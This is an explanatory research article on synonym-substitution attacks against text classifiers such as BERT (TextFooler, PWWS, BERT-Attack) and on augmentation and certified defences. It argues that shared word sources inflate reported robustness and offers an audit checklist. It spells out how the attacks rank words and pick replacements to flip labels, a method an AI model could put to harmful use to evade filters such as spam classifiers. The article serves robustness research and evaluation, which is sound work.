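# Shared synonym sources in text attacks and defences: how they inflate robustness gains from augmentation, and how to test for it

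## Background: how text attacks and augmentation choose replacement words

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review. Researchers test how stable these labels are with word-substitution attacks. These algorithms replace words in an input until the classifier errs, and are designed to keep the input's meaning. Each attack takes its replacement words from a word source, which may be a dictionary such as WordNet, a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses near one another) or a language model. The words that the source offers for a given word form that word's candidate set.

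Developers often try to make a classifier more robust through augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Augmentation also needs replacement words, which developers commonly take from the same few sources that attackers use.

### One film review under attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack named TextFooler. One of its examples starts from a line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target is a recurrent neural network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The attacker cannot look inside the network, but can submit any text and see the resulting label and confidence scores.

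TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes one word at a time, resubmits the sentence and records how far the score for the correct label drops. For a word $w$ in a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, the importance score is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where $F_Y$ is the classifier's score for $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If the deletion alone changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in the score of the new label. The attack then discards function words such as "the" and "when". One would expect "contrived", which carries much of the complaint, to land near the top. The ranking does a lot of the work. With BERT, a large pre-trained language model, as the target, the attack cut accuracy on film reviews from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent. When Jin and colleagues picked positions at random and changed the same share of words, accuracy stayed at 68.3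 per cent.

For each important word, the attack then takes the 50 nearest words in a set of counter-fitted vectors (explained below) and keeps as candidates those whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. A candidate must also have the same part of speech as the original word, and the new sentence must stay close to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. In a review that mentions "melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used this sentence-similarity check and with "mise" when it didn't.

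TextFooler tries each remaining candidate in the sentence. If any of them change the label, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In the example, TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These replacements changed the network's label, although a human reader still sees a bad review.

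Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 altered versions of the text, recombines the better-scoring ones and makes further replacements for up to 20 rounds. It picks the words to replace at random, favouring those with many close neighbours, rather than ranking them by importance. One successful attack changed a review's classification from negative to positive by replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and "kids" with "youngsters". The genetic attack succeeded on 97 per cent of film reviews, while the same replacement routine applied greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52 per cent, so attacks that share a word source can still differ considerably in strength.

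### The word sources

**WordNet** is a lexical database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, work through the review "I highly recommend it". In the sense of expressing a good opinion, "recommend" shares a set with "commend". In the sense of pushing for something, it shares a set with "urge" and "advocate". Attacks that use WordNet usually merge the sets, so all three words become candidates, although only "commend" fits the review. The best-known attack of this kind is PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), which applies no further filter to the synonyms, according to the summary in Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), *BERT is Robust!*

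**HowNet** describes each sense of a word using sememes, the smallest units of meaning that its compilers distinguish. Words whose senses have the same sememes can replace one another, so the candidates may include words that are not dictionary synonyms. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites Zang and colleagues (2020) for the attack that uses sememes. The attack searches for a successful combination of replacements with particle swarm optimisation, which moves many trial solutions towards the best ones found so far.

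**GloVe vectors** are built from counts of which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Near neighbours therefore appear in similar contexts but don't always have similar meanings. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, found that in some vector sets the nearest neighbour of "worst" is "better", a swap that would reverse the meaning of a review. They chose GloVe and used only the five nearest words, which gave "silly" for "foolish" and "terribly" for "awfully". Their claim that this guarantees similar meaning is too strong, since GloVe vectors are also based only on context. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses GloVe, combined with a new genetic search.

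**Counter-fitted vectors** address the antonym problem. They are existing word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Both TextFooler and the genetic attack use them. Chiang and Lee list the 30 nearest neighbours of "team", a word from a news item about a private spaceflight team. The neighbours include "squad", "group" and "panel", but also "appliance", "chore" and "computers". How many such replacements preserve meaning is a separate and serious problem.

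**Masked language models** such as BERT are trained to predict hidden words from their surroundings. If an attack hides "team" in the spaceflight item, BERT predicts words that would fit the gap, such as "company", "sponsor" and "rocket". If the attack leaves "team" visible, BERT's predictions for that position are closer to the original word, such as "crew", "club", "committee" and "firm". *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) leaves the word visible, because a hidden "cat" in "I like the cat" could just as well be "dog". BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so in some tasks the attack still relies on an older resource, the synonym dictionaries from the counter-fitting work, to remove antonyms.

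BAE, another attack from 2020, also takes its candidates from BERT. According to Chiang and Lee, BERT-Attack hides the word being replaced and BAE leaves it visible. Their description of BERT-Attack contradicts the BERT-Attack paper, so their description of BAE needs checking too.

For someone building a defence, the difference between fixed and context-dependent sources matters more than these details. Before any filtering, WordNet, HowNet and the vector sets return the same list for "team" in every sentence, so a defender can compute that list in advance, whereas BERT's list changes with the sentence. The lists can also overlap very little. Of the 30 counter-fitted neighbours of "team", only "group" and "teams" also appear among BERT's predictions when the word is left visible, though a single word can't be used to estimate the overlap across a whole vocabulary.

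| Attack | Original word source | Candidates and main filters | Details from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 nearest words within a set distance; a language model keeps the 4 that fit best | Alzantot and colleagues |
| PWWS | WordNet | Synonyms; no further filter | Hauser and colleagues |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 nearest words with cosine above 0.7; part of speech; sentence similarity | Jin and colleagues |
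| TextBugger | GloVe vectors, plus four kinds of character edit | 5 nearest words; similarity of the whole text | Li and colleagues |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word left visible | Top predictions; antonym filter in some tasks | *BERT-ATTACK* |
| BAE | BERT | Top 50 predictions; strict sentence similarity | Hauser and colleagues |
| Particle-swarm attack | HowNet | Words with matching sememes | Formento and colleagues |

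The same attack can use different replacement words in different experiments, because published evaluations often run a toolkit's version instead of the original code. Hauser et al. and Chiang and Lee both give a cosine cut-off of 0.5 for TextFooler, while the original paper gives 0.7. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) describes TextBugger as drawing on counter-fitted vectors, which would give it the same word source as TextFooler.

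### Augmentation with the same words

*A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) counts any method that transforms training data as augmentation, including the use of attack algorithms to produce training examples. The main condition is label preservation, which means the altered text must still deserve its label. Replacing a name in a review usually preserves the label, but adding a stray "not" may make it wrong. Near-synonyms seem safe, so augmentation and attacks use the same lists. In the film review above, a developer could look up "contrived" in the counter-fitted vectors, replace it with "engineered", and add the altered sentence to the training data as another negative review.

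The variant that needs the least compute replaces words at random, without checking whether the change fools the model. Hauser and colleagues do this during training. For each batch of texts, they use the model's gradients to find the most important words, up to 40 per cent of each text, and collect every counter-fitted neighbour of those words above a cosine threshold. They then draw a replacement $v$ for the original word $w$ with a probability proportional to $1 - \cos(w, v)$. This favours more distant neighbours, because attacks tend to end up using those. The model trains on the original and altered batches together.

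This lowered TextFooler's success rate from 90.5 to 29.8 per cent on short Yelp reviews and from 85.0 to 52.4 per cent on the news collection AG News. The augmentation drew on the same vectors as the attack, and Hauser and colleagues always set its threshold to the value that the attack uses. TextFooler is therefore a matched attack, meaning a test attack that uses the word source the defence was trained with.

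A second approach runs a real attack on the training texts, stores the examples that fooled the model and retrains with them. The results are mixed:

- Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 such examples to the 25,000 reviews of their training set. The retrained model classified nearly all of the stored examples correctly, yet a fresh attack on test reviews succeeded as often as before. They put this down to the diversity of their attack's output. Hauser and colleagues offer a plainer explanation for weak results of this kind: attacks are slow, so researchers cannot produce enough examples.
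- Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with stored TextFooler examples, and its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack on film reviews rose from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent.
- When Formento and colleagues tried the same recipe on film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 13.8 to 11.8 per cent, while that of RoBERTa, a related model, rose from 12.0 to 21.4.

The result of Alzantot and colleagues shows why any test of a defence has to rerun the attack. A high score on stored adversarial examples is weak evidence that a model will resist a new attack, because the attack searches again, this time against the retrained model.

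Adversarial training in the stricter sense generates new examples at every pass through the data, or even for every batch, to keep up with the changing model. The usual reference point is A2T ("Attack to Train"; Yoo and Qi, 2021). According to Chiang and Lee, it takes 20 candidates per word from either counter-fitted vectors or BERT, which are also the sources used by TextFooler and BERT-Attack, respectively. It is unclear whether regenerating the examples is worth the extra computation. Formento and colleagues tried it for their own defence, with BERT on film reviews, and found no significant improvement over generating the examples once at the start. Some other methods shift the word vectors inside the model and never choose replacement words, so they have no word source to share with an attack.

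### Three measures from one set of counts

An evaluation sorts the tested texts into three groups. The attack skips a text that the model already misclassifies. It succeeds on a text if it changes a correct label to a wrong one, and it fails if the label holds. Formento and colleagues define the two standard measures from these groups:

- **Accuracy under attack** is the number of failed attacks divided by the number of all tested texts.
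- **Attack success rate** is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of texts that the attack did not skip.

The **robustness gain** of a defence is its accuracy under attack minus the accuracy of the undefended model under the same attack.

Their own results for BERT on film reviews are an example. Their defence, SemRoDe, trains on stored adversarial examples and adds a penalty that pulls together the model's internal representations of original and altered texts. The table shows their percentages as counts per 1,000 texts, for a model trained with TextFooler examples and then attacked by TextFooler.

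| | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped (already wrong) | 140 | 142 |
| Attack succeeds | 722 | 468 |
| Attack fails | 138 | 390 |
| Accuracy under attack | 138 / 1,000 = 13.8% | 390 / 1,000 = 39.0% |
| Attack success rate | 722 / 860 = 84.0% | 468 / 858 = 54.5% |

The robustness gain is 39.0 − 13.8 = 25.2 percentage points.

The two standard measures, accuracy under attack and attack success rate, can rank defences differently. In the same comparison, the defences DSRM and InfoBERT kept 20.0 and 19.6 per cent accuracy under TextFooler, which puts DSRM slightly ahead. But the attack success rate was also higher for DSRM, at 77.2 per cent compared with 76.3 per cent for InfoBERT, which makes DSRM look slightly worse. The rankings differ because DSRM classified 87.6 per cent of the unaltered reviews correctly and InfoBERT only 82.6 per cent, so the attack had more correct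 labels to overturn with DSRM. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on unaltered texts.

The 25.2-point gain was measured against TextFooler, whose own neighbour lists supplied the replacement words for the training examples. The same is true of the 7.2 points that Jin and colleagues gained by retraining, and of the drop in success rate that Hauser and colleagues achieved with random replacement. An attacker outside the laboratory need not use those lists, so it is unclear whether these gains would hold against other replacement words.

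## How a shared word source raises the score, and when sharing is legitimate

Training on the attacker's own replacement words may teach a classifier to ignore those particular words, or to cope with rewording in general. Either would raise accuracy under the matched attack, so we can't tell from that accuracy which one happened.

### Three sets of words

For a word $w$ in a given text, $A(w)$ is the attacker's set of candidate replacements, and $D(w)$ is the set of replacements the developer used to build or train the defence. $V(w)$ is the set of valid replacements, which preserve the text's meaning and correct label. No word source lists $V(w)$, because it depends on the sentence and on human judgement.

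In the earlier example, "I highly recommend it", the attacker can use WordNet to replace "recommend" with "commend", "urge" or "advocate". In an invented case, the defender trained with "commend" and "suggest", and careful readers would accept "commend", "suggest" and "endorse" as replacements.

- "Commend" belongs to all three sets. The model has practised on it, so resistance to "commend" is poor evidence about any other word.
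- "Urge" and "advocate" belong only to $A$. The model has not seen them in training, but they are also invalid here, so a successful attack with "urge" may not reveal a real fault.
- "Suggest" belongs to $D$ and $V$. The defender spent effort on it, and this attack never tries it.
- "Endorse" belongs only to $V$. A person trying to evade the classifier could use it, yet neither the training nor the test includes it.

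Coverage is the share of the attacker's candidates that the defender also has, $|A \cap D| / |A|$. Here it is one third.

### Robust accuracy over a set

An attack may change many words at once, so the object to study is the collection of all texts that the attacker could produce. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define it as follows, where $S(x_i)$ contains the allowed replacements for the word at position $i$ and the original word itself:

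$$B_S(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x_i) \text{ for every position } i\}$$

In one of their examples, the attacker may change "made" to "delivered", "best" to "better" and "films" to "movies". Keeping or changing each word gives $2^3 = 8$ versions of the review. With the word lists in their experiments, the median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, has about $10^{31}$ versions.

Robust accuracy over $S$ is the share of test texts that the classifier $f$ gets right in every allowed version:

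$$R_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_k \text{ for every } x' \in B_S(x_k)\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds for text $k$ and 0 otherwise. If the attacker adds "endorse" to the list for "recommend", all the old versions of the review remain available and some new ones join them. A text that failed in an old version still fails, and a text that passed may now fail in a new one. Enlarging the set therefore cannot raise robust accuracy, so $R_T \le R_S$ whenever $S$ is contained in a larger set $T$.

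Robust accuracy over counter-fitted neighbours and WordNet together can therefore be no higher than robust accuracy over counter-fitted neighbours alone. Robust accuracy over WordNet alone could be higher or lower, since neither source contains the other.

Nobody can check all $10^{31}$ versions, so evaluators work with bounds on $R_A$. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because the search may miss a version that would have fooled the model. The rule about larger sets doesn't apply to accuracy under attack. A greedy attack with a query limit can do worse with a longer synonym list, because it uses more queries on each word.

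### Overstatement relative to a named attacker

Let $G_a$ be the robustness gain under attack $a$. The overstatement is the gain under the attack that the evaluator ran, minus the gain under the attack that matters:

$$O = G_{\text{tested}} - G_{\text{target}}$$

The formula uses gains because the two attacks can differ in strength before any defence is applied. In an invented example, a defence raises accuracy from 10 to 50 per cent under the tested attack, a gain of 40 points, and from 40 to 65 per cent under the target attack, a gain of 25 points. The overstatement is 15 points, even though the defended model scores higher under the target attack.

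The target attack needs to be named because a defence's gain depends on which attack it faces. If people reword messages with a language model to get past a spam filter, for example, an attack that takes its candidate words from BERT is a better target than one that takes them from WordNet. The same defence could show an overstatement of 15 points relative to one attacker and none relative to another. The two attacks must also search in the same way, so that $O$ reflects only the difference in candidate words.

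### Why a few unseen words matter so much

The following model is invented and deliberately crude. A text has 20 candidate substitutions. Each one that the classifier saw in training succeeds with probability 0.02, each unseen one succeeds with probability 0.20, and all of them succeed or fail independently. With $s$ seen and $u$ unseen candidates, the text survives with probability

$$P = 0.98^{s} \times 0.80^{u}$$

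The third column of the table gives the result. The last column changes one number, as explained below.

| Coverage | Seen / unseen | Survival if unseen words succeed at 0.20 | Survival if unseen words succeed at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 / 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 95% | 19 / 1 | 54% | 65% |
| 90% | 18 / 2 | 44% | 63% |
| 50% | 10 / 10 | 9% | 49% |
| 0% | 0 / 20 | 1% | 36% |

Survival falls steeply because the attacker needs only one success. Replacing a seen candidate with an unseen one multiplies the chance of survival by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Even 90 per cent coverage, with two of the 20 words unseen, lowers survival by 22 points. An undefended model, against which each of the 20 candidates succeeds with probability 0.20, survives 1 per cent of the time. The defence therefore raises survival by about 66 points against a fully matched attacker, but by only 8 against one with half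 its words outside the defender's list, so the matched test overstates the gain against the second attacker by 58 points.

Most of this comes from assuming that the model learns nothing about unseen words from the words it trained on, which is probably too pessimistic. A model that has learned to keep its label when "contrived" becomes "engineered" may also cope better with "artificial". The last column assumes that training helps with unseen words too, lowering their success rate to 0.05. Survival is then 36 per cent even when the defence shares no words with the attacker. A fully matched test yields only the top row, where both columns show 67 per cent, so an evaluator can't use it to distinguish a model that memorised a list from one that learned something broader.

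The assumption that candidates succeed independently is also doubtful. If all 20 candidates succeeded or failed together on a given text, survival would be 98 per cent at full coverage and 80 per cent at none, a much smaller drop than under independence. Real texts probably lie somewhere between these two cases, since a review near the classifier's decision boundary is likely to be vulnerable to many different words. The crude model also ignores attacks that combine several substitutions. Jia and colleagues describe a review whose label flipped when the attack changed only "found" to "discovered", and another in which it changed 15 words, including turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky".

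### Full coverage without a high score

A developer can share every word with the attacker and still end up with a weak defence, because the attacker can combine those words in ways the training texts did not. Jia and colleagues tested this by adding four altered copies of each training text. They drew the replacement words at random from the same lists that the test attack, a version of the genetic attack, would use, so the two word sources overlapped completely.

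They compared this augmentation with ordinary training and with certified training, which tries to guarantee the label for every allowed version. The figures are for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which a proof of robustness succeeds, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
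|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Augmentation from the attacker's lists | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Four random copies are a tiny sample of the versions that the attack can search. Using up to 64 copies helped somewhat, but accuracy under attack stayed far below that of certified training. The gap was much smaller on SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs, where the attacker could change only one sentence of each pair. A simple model that adds up word vectors had 68.5 per cent accuracy under attack with augmentation, 75.0 per cent with certified training and 40.5 per cent with neither.

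A poor score under a matched attack is thus quite informative, because the defence failed even though the attack used the same word source. A good score is ambiguous, because it may partly reflect the shared words. Sharing a source doesn't bias a comparison between training methods that both use it. Augmentation and certified training used the same words here, so vocabulary can't explain the 40-point difference between them on IMDB.

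### What a certificate covers

Certified defences aim to prove that no combination of words from a declared set can change the label, so the shared list is part of their claim. Jia and colleagues declare up to eight nearest neighbours for each word, within a distance limit in the counter-fitted vectors. They train against all of these neighbours and apply the genetic attack's language-model filter only at test time, so the attacker's set always lies inside the defender's.

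Their proof uses interval bound propagation, which works in three steps:

1. For each position in the text, take the vectors of the original word and all its allowed replacements, and find the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed word.
2. Pass the ranges through the network layer by layer. At each layer, calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, given the ranges from the layer before.
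3. Look at the range of the final score. If even its worst value gives the correct label, no combination of allowed words can change that label.

Certified training minimises a mixture of the normal loss and the worst-case loss from these ranges. On IMDB it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent. The method also works poorly with large models, because the ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges became too loose to use with BERT.

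Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would be a simpler way to get a guarantee. Jia and colleagues found that, because neighbours have neighbours of their own, this would give a single vector to 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) offer a certificate that works with BERT and needs no access to the model's internals. Their synonym table pairs words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in GloVe vectors that they adjusted, partly by counter-fitting. The defended system makes many copies of the input, replaces the words in each copy at random, and returns the label the model gives most often. The replacements come from a wider list than the synonym table, with up to 100 words for each original word.

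The proof relies on overlap between these wider lists. If "film" and "movie" have nearly the same list, then random copies of a text with "film" look much like random copies of a text with "movie", and the votes can't differ much. For each word $x$, let $q_x$ be the smallest share of its list that it has in common with the list of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may replace every word, the vote share of any label can shift by at most

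$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_{x_i}$$

The attacker could move $q_X$ of the vote from the correct label to the runner-up, so the certificate holds if the correct label leads by more than $2q_X$. Suppose the correct label wins by 80 per cent to 20, a lead of 0.60. If the text has three replaceable words with $q_x = 0.95$ each, $2q_X$ is about 0.29 and the certificate holds. With ten such words and the same vote, $2q_X$ is about 0.80 and the certificate fails. Ye and colleagues estimate the votes from random samples, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

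The length of the wider lists involves a trade-off. On IMDB, with a convolutional network, certified accuracy peaked at 81.2 per cent with lists of 100 words. With lists of up to 1,000 words, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.5 per cent. SAFER builds its lists by following chains of synonyms, much like the chains that joined "good" to "bad", though it keeps only the closest words. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for connecting unrelated words in this way and shows its accuracy on unaltered text falling from 96 to 82 per cent as robustness rises.

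**A certificate gives no guarantee about substitutions outside the declared set.** If the table for "recommend" contains "commend" and "suggest", and an attacker writes "endorse", the theorem doesn't apply, and the model's prediction may or may not change. Interval bounds are a small exception because they hold for every point in the box, so they also cover any unlisted word whose vector falls inside it. An evaluator can check this for a given word but has no reason to assume it. Ye and colleagues leave what they call the "out-of-list attack" to future work.

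This limit is easy to miss when a certificate is compared with an attack. TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT to 20.1 per cent accuracy on IMDB, while SAFER certified 87.35 per cent of reviews. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35 per cent, which follows only if TextFooler is confined to SAFER's synonym table. With its original settings, TextFooler accepts counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity as low as 0.7, and some of those words would fall outside a table with a cutoff of 0.8.

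In some certificates even a listed word can fall outside the guarantee. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, rank the synonyms of each word by similarity and add up the ranks of all the replacements in a text. Replacing a word with its nearest synonym costs 1, and with its tenth-nearest costs 10. The certificate holds while the total stays within a radius

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log(1 - p_A + p_B)\right\}$$

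where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's vote share, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\epsilon$ is 5 divided by the number of synonyms. With 100 synonyms and invented vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 32. That covers eight words replaced with their fourth-nearest synonyms, but not one word replaced with its fortieth. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, so a figure such as their 89.6 per cent for BERT on IMDB is hard to interpret without a radius beside it.

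Zhang and colleagues also tested "unseen" attacks. For TextFooler, they collected examples that had fooled an undefended model and ran certification on 500 of them for each dataset and model. Their defence averaged 88.0 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 86.5 for SAFER and, by construction, 0 for the undefended model. But the stored examples were generated against the undefended model, so the figure is weak evidence of how the defended system would handle a fresh TextFooler attack.

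### What may a defender know?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that it is unrealistic to give a defence access to the attacker's synonym set, because real attackers can choose any words they like. Their benchmark, TextDefender, runs many defences against the same attacks and bars the defences from using that set. They ask future researchers to report results under the same restriction. In their own tests, the attackers' synonyms come from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' from GloVe, although the two sets still overlap heavily.

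The argument is right about open-ended attackers, but it doesn't distinguish what a developer knows from what a developer controls. A developer can know the counter-fitted vectors, since anyone can download them, and a sensible one would train with every public source that helps. A rule against this makes the defence weaker than it needs to be. But the developer can't stop an attacker from using another source, and an attacker who knows the developer's list has every reason to look outside it. A held-out source is therefore best understood as a stand-in for whatever words the developer failed to include.

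Formento and colleagues, who developed SemRoDe, want defences tested both with the word source used in training and with a different one. The three positions support different conclusions.

Jia and colleagues certify that for 74.2 per cent of the tested reviews, no combination of words from the declared lists changes the label. This is stronger than any attack result, because it doesn't depend on how well someone searched. The defender can legitimately know the lists, as long as the claim names them. Calling the model "robust to synonym substitution" would overstate the result, because the proof covers only those lists.

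A held-out test alone supports a claim about words the defence did not train on, which is closer to what most users need. Its score is still only an upper bound on robustness, because it comes from a single search with a single synonym source. The test also can't show whether a low score comes from a weak training method or just from missing words in the defender's list.

With both tests, an evaluator can calculate how much the matched test overstates the gain relative to the held-out attacker. A small difference suggests that the defence learned something beyond its list, provided the two sources really differ. A large one suggests that much of the matched gain depended on the shared words. Li, Xu and colleagues found sizeable differences for the three defences they tested both ways.

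### A recent case

In 2025 the word lists behind a result could still be hard to pin down. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, share the objection to defenders who know the attacker's synonyms. Their own defence penalises a model for being sensitive to its inputs. A growth bound matrix $M$ contains, for each output $i$ and input coordinate $j$, a limit on how fast the output can change:

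$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\right| \le M_{ij}$$

Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss. For convolutional networks and S4, a newer type of sequence model, the entries come directly from the model's weights, so the defence has no candidate set to share with an attack. For recurrent networks, the calculation also needs ranges for the word vectors and internal states. The paper does not tie these ranges to a named synonym list.

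Bouri and Saoud may have tested against much less varied attacks than their list suggests. They name PWWS, the genetic attack, TextFooler and the particle-swarm attack, each with its original word source, which would bring in WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet. But they also specify a "perturbation setting" of eight nearest neighbours in GloVe, citing Jia and colleagues, who took their neighbours from counter-fitted vectors and used GloVe only as input to the classifier. It is unclear whether the eight neighbours limit the attacks, the rival defences or both. If they limit the attacks, then all the attacks on the convolutional and recurrent networks used the same short list.

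One row of the results would fit that reading. A convolutional network with the certified training of Jia and colleagues keeps 75.9, 76.0 and 75.9 per cent accuracy under PWWS, the genetic attack and the particle-swarm attack. Figures this close would be surprising if the three attacks used very different words, though a model that resists word substitutions in general could also produce them. The growth-bound defence's scores vary more, at 76.3, 76.6 and 84.3 per cent. The published code should settle the question.

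The paper's headline claim is "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. In the results table, 84.3 per cent is the recurrent network's accuracy under the particle-swarm attack, and its lead over interval bound propagation under that attack is exactly 16.7 points. The figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy from one search, not a proof covering every substitution in a declared set. The theory limits how far each output can move for a given change in the word vectors, so it could yield a certificate, but the table doesn't contain one.

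A comparison on BERT has a similar problem. For accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6 per cent for their own defence and 84.4 per cent for Text-CRS. The Text-CRS figure matches the certified accuracy that Zhang and colleagues obtained on stored examples, all of which had already fooled an undefended model. That model would score zero on those examples, but undefended BERT scores 10.3 per cent in Bouri and Saoud's table, so the two defences don't seem to have faced the same test. The same table lists SAFER at 9.5 per cent under TextFooler, while Li, Xu and colleagues report 39.5. Until someone reruns these defences with the same attack and the same candidate words, the 6.2-point lead over Text-CRS is weak evidence that the new defence is better.

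## Tracing word sources and measuring their overlap

To audit word sources, the evaluator first records where every attack and every defence in an experiment gets its replacement words. A few lines of such records would have settled what Bouri and Saoud's limit of eight neighbours applied to. The evaluator then counts how many of the attacker's words the defence has already used.

### What to write down

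A word source can enter an experiment at four points, and the same source may enter at several of them.

- It can propose candidates, as the counter-fitted vectors do in TextFooler.
- It can filter candidates that another source proposed, as the antonym dictionaries do in BERT-Attack.
- It can supply the words for augmentation.
- It can alter inputs at test time, as SAFER's word lists do.

Filters need the most care. The name of an attack often tells a reader what proposes its words, but hardly ever what removes them.

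| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Source | The exact dictionary edition, vector file or language model |
| Software | The toolkit and its version, or the original code |
| Number of candidates | The most words the source may offer for one word, and how many it offers in practice |
| Word-similarity cut-off | The value, and the vectors used to calculate it |
| Sentence-similarity cut-off | The value, its unit, and the text that the filter uses for comparison |
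| Stop words | The list of words that the attack or defence never changes |
| Missing words | What a filter does with a word that has no vector |
| Point of entry | Proposal, filter, augmentation or test time |

The number of candidate replacements per word can affect accuracy under attack as much as the defence does. Formento and colleagues trained SemRoDe, their defence for BERT, on film reviews altered by TextFooler with 50 candidates per word. They then varied the number TextFooler could use in the test. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent and the gain in percentage points.

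| Candidates per word in the test | Undefended | Defended | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8 | 75.2 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 33.8 | 51.8 | 18.0 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 39.4 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 32.6 | 20.6 |
| 150 | 12.0 | 32.6 | 20.6 |

The gain is largest when testing and training use the same number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the attacker can use words that were absent from the defence's training, and the defended model loses 6.8 points while the undefended one loses 1.8. This would be expected if part of the gain depended on the particular 50 words, but Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 500 texts, so some of the difference may be noise. The rows for 100 and 150 are identical, which suggests that something else had already capped the list. The checklist therefore includes the number of words a source provides in practice.

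Sentence-similarity cut-offs are easy to misread because papers report them in different units. Formento and colleagues allow an angle of up to 0.5 radians between the vectors of the original and altered sentences, which they convert to a similarity of $1 - 0.5/\pi = 0.84$. Hauser and colleagues give the same TextFooler setting as a cosine of 0.878, which is $\cos(0.5)$. So 0.5, 0.84 and 0.878 can all describe the same filter. In the toolkit's version of TextFooler, 0.5 is also the cosine cut-off for single words.

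The text used for comparison matters even more. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so the meaning can drift a little at every step. When they made the filter compare with the original and kept the same nominal cut-off, TextFooler's success rate against an undefended BERT fell from 84.99 to 24.95 per cent on AG News and from 90.47 to 49.22 per cent on Yelp.

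### Toolkit names and defaults

Many evaluations run their attacks through TextAttack, an open-source Python toolkit that packages published attacks as "recipes". Each recipe combines a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that filter them, a search method, and a goal that defines success. The documentation lists 24 recipes. The table groups them by the source of their replacement words, and TextBugger's placement is based on the source code.

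| Source of replacement words | Recipes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | TextFooler, genetic attack, two later versions of the genetic attack, Kuleshov, A2T, Seq2Sick | 7 |
| Counter-fitted vectors, with character edits | TextBugger | 1 |
| WordNet | PWWS, LEAP, French recipe, Spanish recipe | 4 |
| Masked language model | BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE | 3 |
| HowNet | Particle-swarm attack | 1 |
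| HowNet and a masked language model, with character edits | Chinese recipe | 1 |
| None of these | CheckList, DeepWordBug, HotFlip, input reduction, Pruthi, Morpheus, Bad Characters | 7 |

Seventeen recipes take words from a dictionary, a set of vectors or a language model, and eight of those use counter-fitted vectors. TextFooler, TextBugger and the genetic attack are all among the eight, so an evaluation with these three attacks has only one word source. Word vectors also play a part in the last row, where HotFlip chooses words using the model's gradients and then filters them with a constraint on word-vector similarity.

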